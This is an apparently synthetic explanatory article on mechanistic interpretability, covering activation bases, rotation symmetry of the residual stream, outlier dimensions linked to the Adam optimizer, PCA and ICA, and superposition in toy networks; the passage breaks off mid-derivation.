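# Superposition, the choice of basis, and sparse autoencoders in interpretability

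## What activations, neurons, features and bases are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output from the numbers and connections inside it. Training produces these computations by adjusting the network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good, so there is no written description of how they work. Researchers can run the network on an input and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. These come in long lists, and before explaining a list, researchers have to choose whether to explain it in terms of single numbers or particular combinations of them.

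The choice is difficult partly because the individual numbers in some parts of a language model are arbitrary, and a different set would do the same job. A network can also store more properties of its input than it has numbers to store them in, which researchers call superposition. From 2023 on, a common response was to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to search the activations for better units. In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire reported that the units a language model already has are easier to interpret than the field had believed, which puts the need for that search in dispute.

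### Inside a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. Layer after layer then adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, which means that it multiplies the stream by a matrix. It computes something from the result, and then it writes: it multiplies by another matrix and adds the product back in. Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A last matrix turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token. (Real transformers also normalise the stream before each read. Elhage and colleagues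 mostly ignore this step because, up to a scaling factor, it can merge into the neighbouring matrices.)

Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens: each consists of several heads working in parallel, and a head reads from the stream of one token and writes into the stream of another. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) handle each token on its own. If x is the residual stream of one token, an MLP layer computes

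h = σ(W_in x)

and then replaces x with

x + W_out h.

The matrix W_in reads the layer's input, and the matrix W_out writes its output. σ is a nonlinearity, a fixed function that the layer applies to each coordinate separately. A simple and common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The formulas omit constant offsets, which change nothing important here.

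Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. To compute h_i, the layer takes the dot product of x with the i-th row of W_in, the neuron's reading vector, and applies σ. The neuron then multiplies h_i by the i-th column of W_out, its writing vector, and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Most recent language models use gated neurons, in a design known as SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two reading vectors. It applies a smooth relative of the ReLU to the dot product of x with the first, then multiplies the result by the dot product of x with the second, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

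The coordinates of the residual stream do not count as neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and a similar number in later layers read from it.

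### Directions and bases

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one stage of its computation, for one token or one image. Examples are the residual stream after the tenth layer and the list h inside an MLP layer. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from this picture.

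A direction is where an arrow points, regardless of its length. The dot product of an activation vector x and a direction d, written as a vector of length 1, measures how far x extends along d. To compute it, we multiply the two lists coordinate by coordinate and add the results. A neuron computes its input from the stream in the same way. Each neuron in a layer is also a direction in the space of h, given by the list with a 1 in that neuron's place and zeros everywhere else. Any other direction is a weighted combination of these neuron directions.

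A basis is a set of directions such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. A basis for an n-dimensional space has n directions. The numbers in the recorded list are the weights for one basis, but there are infinitely many others. For example, the vector (3, 1) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 1 times (0, 1) in the usual basis. It is also 2 times (1, 1) plus 1 times (1, −1), so the same vector has weights 3 and 1 in the first basis and 2 and 1 in the second.

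Suppose a tiny network with two coordinates records how French a text is along (1, 1) and how much it sounds like a question along (1, −1). Both properties raise the first coordinate, but Frenchness raises the second and sounding like a question lowers it. Someone who studied either coordinate alone would see a mixture of the two properties and might conclude that the network had no clear structure. In the basis made of these two directions, each coordinate measures one property. The directions are orthogonal (at right angles, with a dot product of zero), so measuring along the French direction picks up nothing from the question direction.

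### Why interpretability needs units

A researcher could plot activation vectors with two coordinates, but vectors with a thousand coordinates have too many possible values to inspect. Even if each coordinate could only be on or off, there would be 2^1000 possible patterns, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, and real activations vary continuously. Any collection of inputs covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Researchers hope to make the task manageable by splitting activation vectors into parts that each keep their meaning regardless of the other parts. They would then need to learn only one meaning per part.

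Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this property decomposability in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and they add that a decomposition must be possible to find as well as exist. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accordingly make decomposition the first step in reverse engineering a network, followed by describing what each part does and testing the descriptions. When a description fails its test, the description may be wrong or the researcher may have divided the network badly, and it can be hard to tell which.

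Researchers often start from a concept, such as grammatical number, and look for whatever inside the network corresponds to it. This is one way to try to avoid the problem, but it finds only concepts that someone thought to look for, and networks do not always use the concepts people would. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

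### Features and the linear representation assumption

The parts are usually called features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image, the language of a passage, or a mention of a famous person. This definition is loose, and attempts to make it more precise have not got far. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and tentatively used one, in which a feature is roughly a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. This is awkward because it defines what one network represents by reference to a larger network that may not exist.

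Much of the work on superposition and sparse autoencoders makes a further assumption about how features appear in an activation vector. With x for the vector, it is

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k.

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is zero if the feature is absent. In the tiny network above, for example, a text with a strength of 2 for French and 1 for question has the activation vector (3, 1). Only the step that combines the features into the activation vector has to be linear. Working out from raw text whether a sentence is a question may take many layers of nonlinear computation. The number of features, k, can equal or exceed the number of dimensions.

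This is called the linear representation assumption, or hypothesis, and it could be false. The best-known evidence for it comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also expect linear representations because networks consist mostly of linear operations. A property that lies along a direction is available to every neuron in the next layer through a single dot product, whereas a nonlinear encoding would take extra layers to decode. This argument is based on efficiency, and they describe their view of nonlinear encodings as an intuition.

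The formula also combines two claims, as Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) after Engels and colleagues had published work on multidimensional features. The first claim is that features add up when they occur together, and that a stronger feature means a longer arrow pointing the same way. The second is that each feature has just one direction, which could be false even if the first claim is true. For instance, if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week may form one continuous shape in activation space, which seven separate arrows would describe poorly. Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to such shapes with little change, but that much of the field would have to start again if features did not add and scale.

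Features are also supposed to be sparse, meaning that each one is inactive on most inputs. For example, most text is not in French, and very little of it concerns any given celebrity. A list of numbers is also called sparse when most of its entries are zero. If every feature is sparse, nearly all the strengths in the formula are zero on any one input, and a handful of terms accounts for the whole activation vector. That would make explanations short, even for a network with a huge number of features.

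### The neuron for cats and cars

Neurons were the obvious candidates for units, and early results were encouraging. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons and applies a ReLU. One family of these neurons responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each member to a different orientation. The evidence for this is unusually thorough. When the researchers optimised an image to maximise such a neuron's activation, a technique called feature visualization, they got curves. The photographs that activated it most contained curves at the expected angle, and as the researchers rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started. They could also read a procedure for detecting curves from the incoming weights. Finally,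 they set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original.

After thousands of hours of this sort of work, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron (or sometimes another direction) was understandable. But some neurons were harder to interpret. One that became famous, neuron 55 in layer 4e, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and they saw no subtle property that these shared. In October 2026, Cammarata, a co-author of the original report, disputed this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread this neuron and the other standard examples from image models.

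A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. A neuron with several triggers isn't necessarily polysemantic. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that combines separate detectors for dog heads facing left and right, and these count as one feature because "dog head" covers both. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated at first may share a regularity that becomes clear once one understands what the network uses them for.

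If neurons are polysemantic, the connections between them are hard to interpret too. Suppose a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings. The weight between them is a single number, but it covers 25 possible links between their meanings, and a researcher cannot consider any of them separately. A positive weight from the cat and car neuron to a later neuron might reflect a link from cats, from cars or from both.

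Olah and colleagues hoped either to train networks without polysemantic neurons, or to "unfold" an existing network so that its polysemantic neurons split into pure features. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rarer in language models than in image models, which made the need look more pressing. Much of the field looked for other units of analysis. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), most interpretability tools now work with learned features or with directions in the residual stream, and few work with neurons.

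## Why coordinates can be arbitrary, and why rotating them is not enough

Arbitrary coordinates and superposition are separate problems, although researchers often describe the remedy for both as finding a better basis. Changing the basis helps only with arbitrary coordinates. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so no basis has a vector for each feature.

### The symmetry of the residual stream

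An MLP layer replaces x with x + W_out σ(W_in x). Let R be any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, and suppose we want a second model that has Rx in its residual stream wherever the first has x. We can build it by changing only the weights. We multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by R⁻¹ on the right, and every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left. The layer then computes

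Rx + (R W_out) σ((W_in R⁻¹) Rx) = R (x + W_out σ(W_in x)).

Inside the brackets, R⁻¹ cancels R before the nonlinearity acts, so every neuron has the same activation as in the first model. The new writing matrix then multiplies the output by R. Attention heads also read and write through matrices, so the same substitution works for them. At the bottom of the model we multiply each token's starting vector by R, and at the top we multiply the matrix that produces the scores by R⁻¹. The two models give the same scores on every input, although every number in their residual streams may differ.

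For example, suppose the stream holds (3, 1) and a neuron's reading vector is (1, −1), so the neuron's input is 3 − 1 = 2. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn changes the stream to (−1, 3) and the reading vector to (1, 1). The input is still −1 + 3 = 2.

The same R must apply everywhere because all the layers add their outputs into one stream. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes this as a coupling across the whole network, from the token vectors to the output matrix. Even with this constraint, a rotation of 1,280 dimensions has 818,560 adjustable angles, and each setting gives another set of weights for the same function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one can also add coordinates by placing the stream inside a wider space and adjusting the weights so that the model still computes the same thing.

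So the architecture gives us no reason to expect the 17th coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. But a rotation preserves the lengths of activation vectors, the angles between them, and their dot products with the vectors that later layers use to read them. Researchers can study these without worrying about the choice of coordinates.

### Normalization layers

The derivation left out the normalization that real transformers apply before each layer reads the stream. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is its length up to a constant factor. Rotations and reflections preserve length but stretching does not, so R must be orthogonal, meaning its inverse is its transpose, rather than merely invertible.

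Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. This treats the coordinates individually, but a reading matrix always follows, so one can multiply the gains into that matrix and remove them from RMSNorm. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that the rotation symmetry is then exact.

An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction with equal entries in every coordinate. But subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix, so Ashkboos and colleagues move that matrix into the preceding writing matrices. This converts a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model with the same output, and they can then rotate it like any other RMSNorm model.

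Engineers rely on this to compress models. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a trained language model before rounding its numbers to 4 bits. The rotation spreads unusually large values over many coordinates, which makes rounding less damaging. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested QuaRot on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, was about 14,500 with plain rounding and 16.6 with QuaRot (lower is better).

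### Why the symmetry fails for neurons

To rotate the hidden layer of an MLP in the same way, we would need to move the rotation past the nonlinearity, so that σ(Rh) = Rσ(h). This doesn't work with a ReLU. For example, rotating h = (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0.71, 0.71).

No other useful nonlinearity does better, as long as it acts on each coordinate separately. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves this while studying training algorithms, and the argument carries over to neurons. Suppose φ is a function of one number, and applying it to each coordinate commutes with every rotation. A half turn gives φ(−a) = −φ(a), so φ(0) = 0. Rotating (a, b) by 45 degrees puts (a + b)/√2 in the second coordinate, so

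φ((a + b)/√2) = (φ(a) + φ(b))/√2.

With b = 0, this becomes φ(a/√2) = φ(a)/√2. Together the two equations give φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b). Rotations by other angles give φ(ca) = cφ(a) for any constant c, so φ can only multiply its input by a constant. If σ did only that, the whole MLP would be linear.

Some changes to the hidden layer still leave the network's output unchanged. One can renumber the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's activation and halve its writing vector. But these changes don't mix neurons, so the neuron directions remain distinct from the directions between them.

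In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues say that a layer like this has a privileged basis, meaning that something about the architecture makes its coordinate directions special. They think it only makes sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable if the basis is privileged. Even then, the coordinate may not be interpretable, because an elementwise nonlinearity may encourage features to line up with neurons but doesn't force them to.

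### Outlier dimensions

The coordinates of a trained model's residual stream don't all look alike, although by the symmetry argument they should. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, reported that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times as large as any other. This is odd if directions are arbitrary, because a large feature pointing in a random direction would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates. With 1,280 coordinates, that is about one thirty-sixth.

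Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They counted a value as an outlier if it was above 6 or below −6. Over a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 dimensions with at least one outlier.

They also wanted a measure that did not depend on a threshold, so they chose kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. Fourth powers give extreme values a lot of weight. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and it would be about 1,280 if only one of 1,280 coordinates were nonzero.

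With arbitrary coordinates, the expected kurtosis is also 3. The standard way to draw a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescale the vector to length 1. So if a feature's direction is random relative to the coordinates, its entries look like Gaussian draws. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of independent Gaussian draws is Gaussian, so the entries of one token's vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The researchers averaged this kurtosis over many tokens. An average above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but an average of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features' strengths could happen to be Gaussian.

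The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same vectors, as expected from the argument.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. They trained a model whose normalization did not subtract the mean and used a single gain for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme. Others had suggested that limited numerical precision was responsible. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a network might perform better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated a trained model with a loss of about 3.02. The rotation changed the loss by less than it varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

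Rounding could also matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for every layer, while the other used a separate rotation for each read from the stream and each write to it. Both learned essentially as well as the baseline, and in both the stream's kurtosis was close to 3. However, the rotated vectors that the layers received had outliers as heavy as the baseline's in the model with one shared rotation, and only slight outliers in the model with separate rotations. So transformers don't need special coordinates in the stream, but something in training produces them when all the layers work in the same coordinates.

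### Adam and other causes

The main suspected cause was Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models. Plain gradient descent (called SGD when it uses small random batches of data) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so every weight has its own step size.

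This makes Adam depend on the coordinates. Suppose two weights have gradients 2 and 1. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so it moves both weights equally, along (1, 1) if we ignore the minus sign. If we describe the same weights in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes roughly (0.7, 2.1), and Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (1, 0) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent would have stepped along (2, 1) in the original coordinates either way. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that rotating the parameters rotates the gradient, so the whole course of SGD training rotates too.

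Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had not tried another optimizer. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried several in *From Attention to Activation*, using GPT-2-style models with about 130 million parameters and a single normalization gain. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 70 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, scales each weight's step separately. SGD gave 5.0 with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and 3.2 without it. The SGD models needed eight times as much training, but the one with momentum ended with a slightly lower perplexity than the Adam model, so its lack of outliers wasn't due to poor learning.

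SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of coordinates, so I find their other experiment more convincing. They rotated the gradients with fixed random matrices, ran Adam on the result, and rotated the updates back. The kurtosis fell to 3.0, and the perplexity was 26.8, compared with 26.6 for ordinary Adam.

In a comparison of larger models, with 1.4 billion parameters, rotating Adam's coordinates and changing the attention formula so that a head can attend to nothing reduced the kurtosis from about 350 to 3.0 (excluding the first token of each text), again with no loss of quality.

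Singh tested the same property of Adam inside attention heads. A head compares tokens through the product of two matrices, so one can rotate both without changing any output. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition, using the same data in the same order. The models in each pair initially computed the same function, but the weights inside their heads differed by a rotation. With SGD, the two stayed together apart from rounding error. With Adam, they differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as two copies that started a ten-millionth apart, and by the end of training their matrix products differed by 56%. A version of Adam with one step size shared by all weights behaved like SGD, which shows that the separate scaling of each weight caused the difference. The experiment shows that Adam can lead two equivalent models to different solutions, but it doesn't measure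 outliers in the residual stream.

Adam is only part of the explanation. When Kaul and colleagues kept the rotated Adam but gave each coordinate its own normalization gain, the kurtosis rose from 3 to 381. When they went back to the usual attention formula, it rose to 323. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues kept Adam but removed the normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, these changes lowered their version of kurtosis by a factor of up to 10,000 at the same perplexity.

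One possible reason is that outliers are useful to the model. RMSNorm divides by the length of the whole vector, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers for this kind of rescaling. Models with another means of rescaling built into the architecture kept much smaller activations, even when trained with Adam.

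Developers have trained some recent models with a different optimizer, Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and has no separate scale for each weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among them, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 was trained with a variant. But developers usually keep Adam for the token vectors, and Park and colleagues found that switching to Muon in this way lowered excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) only from 1,819 to 1,575. It fell to 0.04 only when they also used a single normalization gain and added a matrix to spread out the token vectors' large values. With all three changes, a model stayed free of outliers through a trillion tokens of training. We therefore can't tell whether a model's stream has a privileged basis just from knowing which optimizer was used.

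### What outliers say about meaning

Outlier dimensions are evidence that training treated some coordinates differently, but not that those coordinates represent anything about the text. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, and they suspect that these are by-products of the optimizer that don't correspond to any meaningful feature. If outliers serve to rescale the rest of the stream, they still don't represent a property of the input. And in the 200-million-parameter model, more than 1,200 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer were not outliers.

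Adam benefits from the usual coordinates. Maes and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model trained 16% more slowly when Adam worked in a random rotation of all the parameters at once. But that rotation mixes weights from different layers, which rotating the residual stream does not do. The models with a rotated stream trained as well as the baseline.

Separate training runs also produce different directions. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, compared two models with 125 million parameters that differed only in their random seed. After Oskin aligned the models by their output directions, their directions for concepts in earlier layers were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. Oskin then drew a basis at random before training and added a loss term that encouraged the earlier layers to use it. The models learned to use that basis and did just as well on downstream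 tests.

Some directions in the stream do matter because of how the model uses them. The output matrix, for example, has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's score depends on how far the final stream extends along its direction. These directions rotate with the stream, so they can matter without breaking the symmetry. Researchers have to use the weights or the data to find them, because the coordinates don't indicate where they are.

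### When a change of basis is enough

If a layer represents no more features than it has dimensions, and no feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others, then some basis gives each feature its own coordinate, even if the directions aren't at right angles. For example, if two features have strengths f₁ and f₂ and directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the dot product of the activation vector with (1, 0) is f₁ + 0.6f₂. The 0.6f₂ is interference, a false signal from the second feature. But the dot product with (1, −0.75) is exactly f₁, because that vector is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8). Similarly, the dot product with (0, 1.25) is exactly f₂.

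This basis is hard to find when we have only the activation vectors and don't know the features. One method is principal component analysis (PCA), which orders its axes by variance. The first axis is the direction along which the vectors vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If the features are uncorrelated, have orthogonal directions and vary by different amounts, these axes are the feature directions. In the tiny network from earlier, with French along (1, 1) and questions along (1, −1), PCA would find both directions as long as one property varied more than the other. If both varied equally, the variance would be the same in every direction and the PCA axes would be arbitrary. And since the axes are always perpendicular, PCA can't recover a non-perpendicular pair like (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

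PCA is good at finding directions a model can do without. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to choose rotations of the residual stream, then deleted the coordinates with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. But high variance does not make a direction important for the prediction. Guda (2026) found that the output direction of the token a model predicts lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance in its residual stream.

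Independent component analysis (ICA) uses more than variance. It assumes the features are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian. It first rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction, which leaves only a rotation to find. ICA picks the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible, because a mixture of independent features is usually closer to Gaussian than the features themselves.

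Kurtosis is one way to measure this. Here it describes how the value along one direction varies over many inputs, whereas the test for outliers used the different coordinates of a single vector. Suppose two independent features each have variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ. Along a direction at angle θ from the first feature, the excess kurtosis is

κ (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis is κ along either feature's own direction and only κ/2 halfway between them. The difference is large for sparse features. A feature that is on for 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of about 95, and an equal mixture of two such features has about 47. If the features are Gaussian, κ is zero and every rotation looks the same.

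ICA can therefore separate features with equal variances, which PCA cannot, and the rescaling step lets it handle directions that aren't perpendicular. But ICA assumes that features are independent, and features of text often occur together, as French and mentions of Paris presumably do. Standard ICA also returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

### Three features in a plane

Now put three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

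d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ add up to zero. Any linear map M sends the zero vector to itself, so Md₁ + Md₂ + Md₃ is also zero. If M sends the first feature to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1), it must send the third to (−1, −1), which changes both coordinates. Mapping the plane into three dimensions doesn't help, because putting the features on separate axes would require (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1) instead of zero. So no change of basis gives each feature its own coordinate.

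If the three features are independent and behave alike, variance and kurtosis are the same in every direction of the plane, which gives PCA and ICA little information for choosing axes. If the features are also never negative and mostly zero, skewness peaks along the three feature directions, so the data do contain some information about them. But a method that returns two perpendicular axes can match at most one of the three.

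This arrangement can still be useful to a network. Suppose the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU. The dot product of any two different feature directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the exact feature values 1, 0 and 0.

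| True strengths | Activation vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | d₁ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | d₁ + d₂ = −d₃ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | d₁ + 0.4d₂ | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active at full strength, each reads as half its true value. If one is much weaker than the other, it disappears from the readout. When all three are at full strength, the vector is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

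How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on half of all inputs. If each is active on only 1% of inputs, this happens on about one input in 3,400. Experiments on small networks show that training produces arrangements like this one when features are sparse enough.

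Some of the errors come from the method of reading and could be avoided. The vector −d₃ equals d₁ + d₂, but it also equals 2d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃ and infinitely many other combinations. If we know that strengths are never negative and look for the combination with the fewest active features, we get the correct strengths of 1, 1 and 0. The same search also recovers the correct strengths for the pair at 1 and 0.4. It fails only when all three features are active, because the vector then doesn't contain enough information to recover their strengths.

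A plane has little room for overlapping features. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.03 in size, so many features can overlap with little interference between any two. For example, Oskin's models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If the identity of each token counts as a feature, the stream has about 65 times as many features as dimensions before the first layer. Only one of these features is active for any given token, which is the easiest case to read.

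### From a basis to a dictionary

Three directions in a plane form a dictionary, a set of directions from which we build vectors as weighted sums. They are not a basis, because a basis allows only one such sum for each vector. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is overcomplete. When researchers say they are looking for a better basis for a network in superposition, they need, strictly speaking, an overcomplete dictionary.

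With an overcomplete dictionary, infinitely many sets of weights give the same vector, so we need a rule to choose among them, such as using as few directions as possible. We also have to learn the directions from data, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

Superposition can occur with or without a privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues point out. An MLP layer's neurons may be special and still too few for its features, while a residual stream with arbitrary coordinates might in principle have room for all of its features. This leaves four cases, each of which calls for a different search:

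| | No more features than dimensions | More features than dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| **No privileged basis** (the residual stream, if we ignore outliers) | Look for a change of basis, for example with ICA, or with PCA if the features are orthogonal and vary by different amounts. Single coordinates are not worth interpreting. | Look for an overcomplete dictionary. The original coordinates give no help in finding it. |
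| **Privileged basis** (the neurons of an MLP layer) | Examine the neurons first, since each may match one feature. If they don't, look for a change of basis. | Look for an overcomplete dictionary, but check the neurons too, since some features may still have a neuron of their own. |

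## Experiments on small networks that store more features than dimensions

Three features can share a plane with some interference. In the thousands of dimensions of a language model, the interference per feature is much lower. But training won't necessarily use the room for extra features, and researchers have studied whether it does mainly in networks small enough to inspect completely.

### How many features fit

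In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to each other, but many more fit if the angles can be slightly off. For two random directions of length 1, the chance that their dot product has absolute value above ε is at most 2exp(−ε²d/2). A set of n directions has about n²/2 pairs. If n is below exp(ε²d/4), the chances for all the pairs add up to less than one, so there must be some set of n directions in which no dot product has absolute value above ε. With 4,096 dimensions, at least about 28,000 directions fit with no dot product above 0.1 in absolute value, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ with none above 0.2.

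The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies the same exponential growth. It states that any n points fit into a space whose dimension is proportional to log n, with the distances between them almost unchanged. If the points are n perpendicular vectors of equal length, they remain almost perpendicular.

These numbers are for one pair at a time, but a network usually has many features active at once. Suppose the network reads one feature with a dot product while k other features are active at strength 1 along random directions. Each adds a false signal with mean zero and variance 1/d. The variances sum to k/d, so the typical size of the noise is √(k/d). For d = 4,096 and k = 50, that is about 0.11, compared with a true signal of 1.

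Sparsity matters because this formula does not include the total number of stored features. For example, the 4,096 dimensions might store 100,000 features, and a later neuron might detect a feature whenever its reading exceeds 0.5. With 50 features active, noise pushes some inactive feature's reading over this threshold about once every three inputs. With 500 active, the typical noise is 0.35, and about 7,600 inactive features cross the threshold on every input.

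Placing the directions more carefully than at random would hardly reduce the average noise. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of n(n − d)/d for the sum of the squared dot products of n directions of length 1, taken over all ordered pairs of distinct directions. When n is much larger than d, the bound is an average of nearly 1/d per pair, and random directions already achieve 1/d. A network can still gain by choosing which features overlap, or by removing small false signals with a nonlinearity.

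A network can also use fewer features than the exponential count suggests. If each feature is active on a fixed fraction p of inputs, adding features raises k. Elhage and colleagues apply a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, and find that the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to d. The bound allows on the order of 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension. Up to a constant factor, that is 22 if each feature is active on 1% of inputs and 145 if each is active on 0.1%.

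### A network that must compress its input

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues built networks whose features they knew because they had made them up. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. A strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into d dimensions and tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

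Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the activation vector h. The transpose Wᵀ reads each feature with a dot product along the same direction, and the bias b shifts each reading before the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight I_i for the importance of each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

One set of networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the networks represented only the five most important, each in its own dimension. As sparsity increased, the networks began to store additional features in opposite pairs, where one direction is the negative of the other. The less important features shared dimensions first, and at high sparsity all the features did. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved the same way.

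Without the ReLU, a network always kept the five most important features, whatever the sparsity. We can see why from a formula that Elhage and colleagues adapt from earlier work on linear networks:

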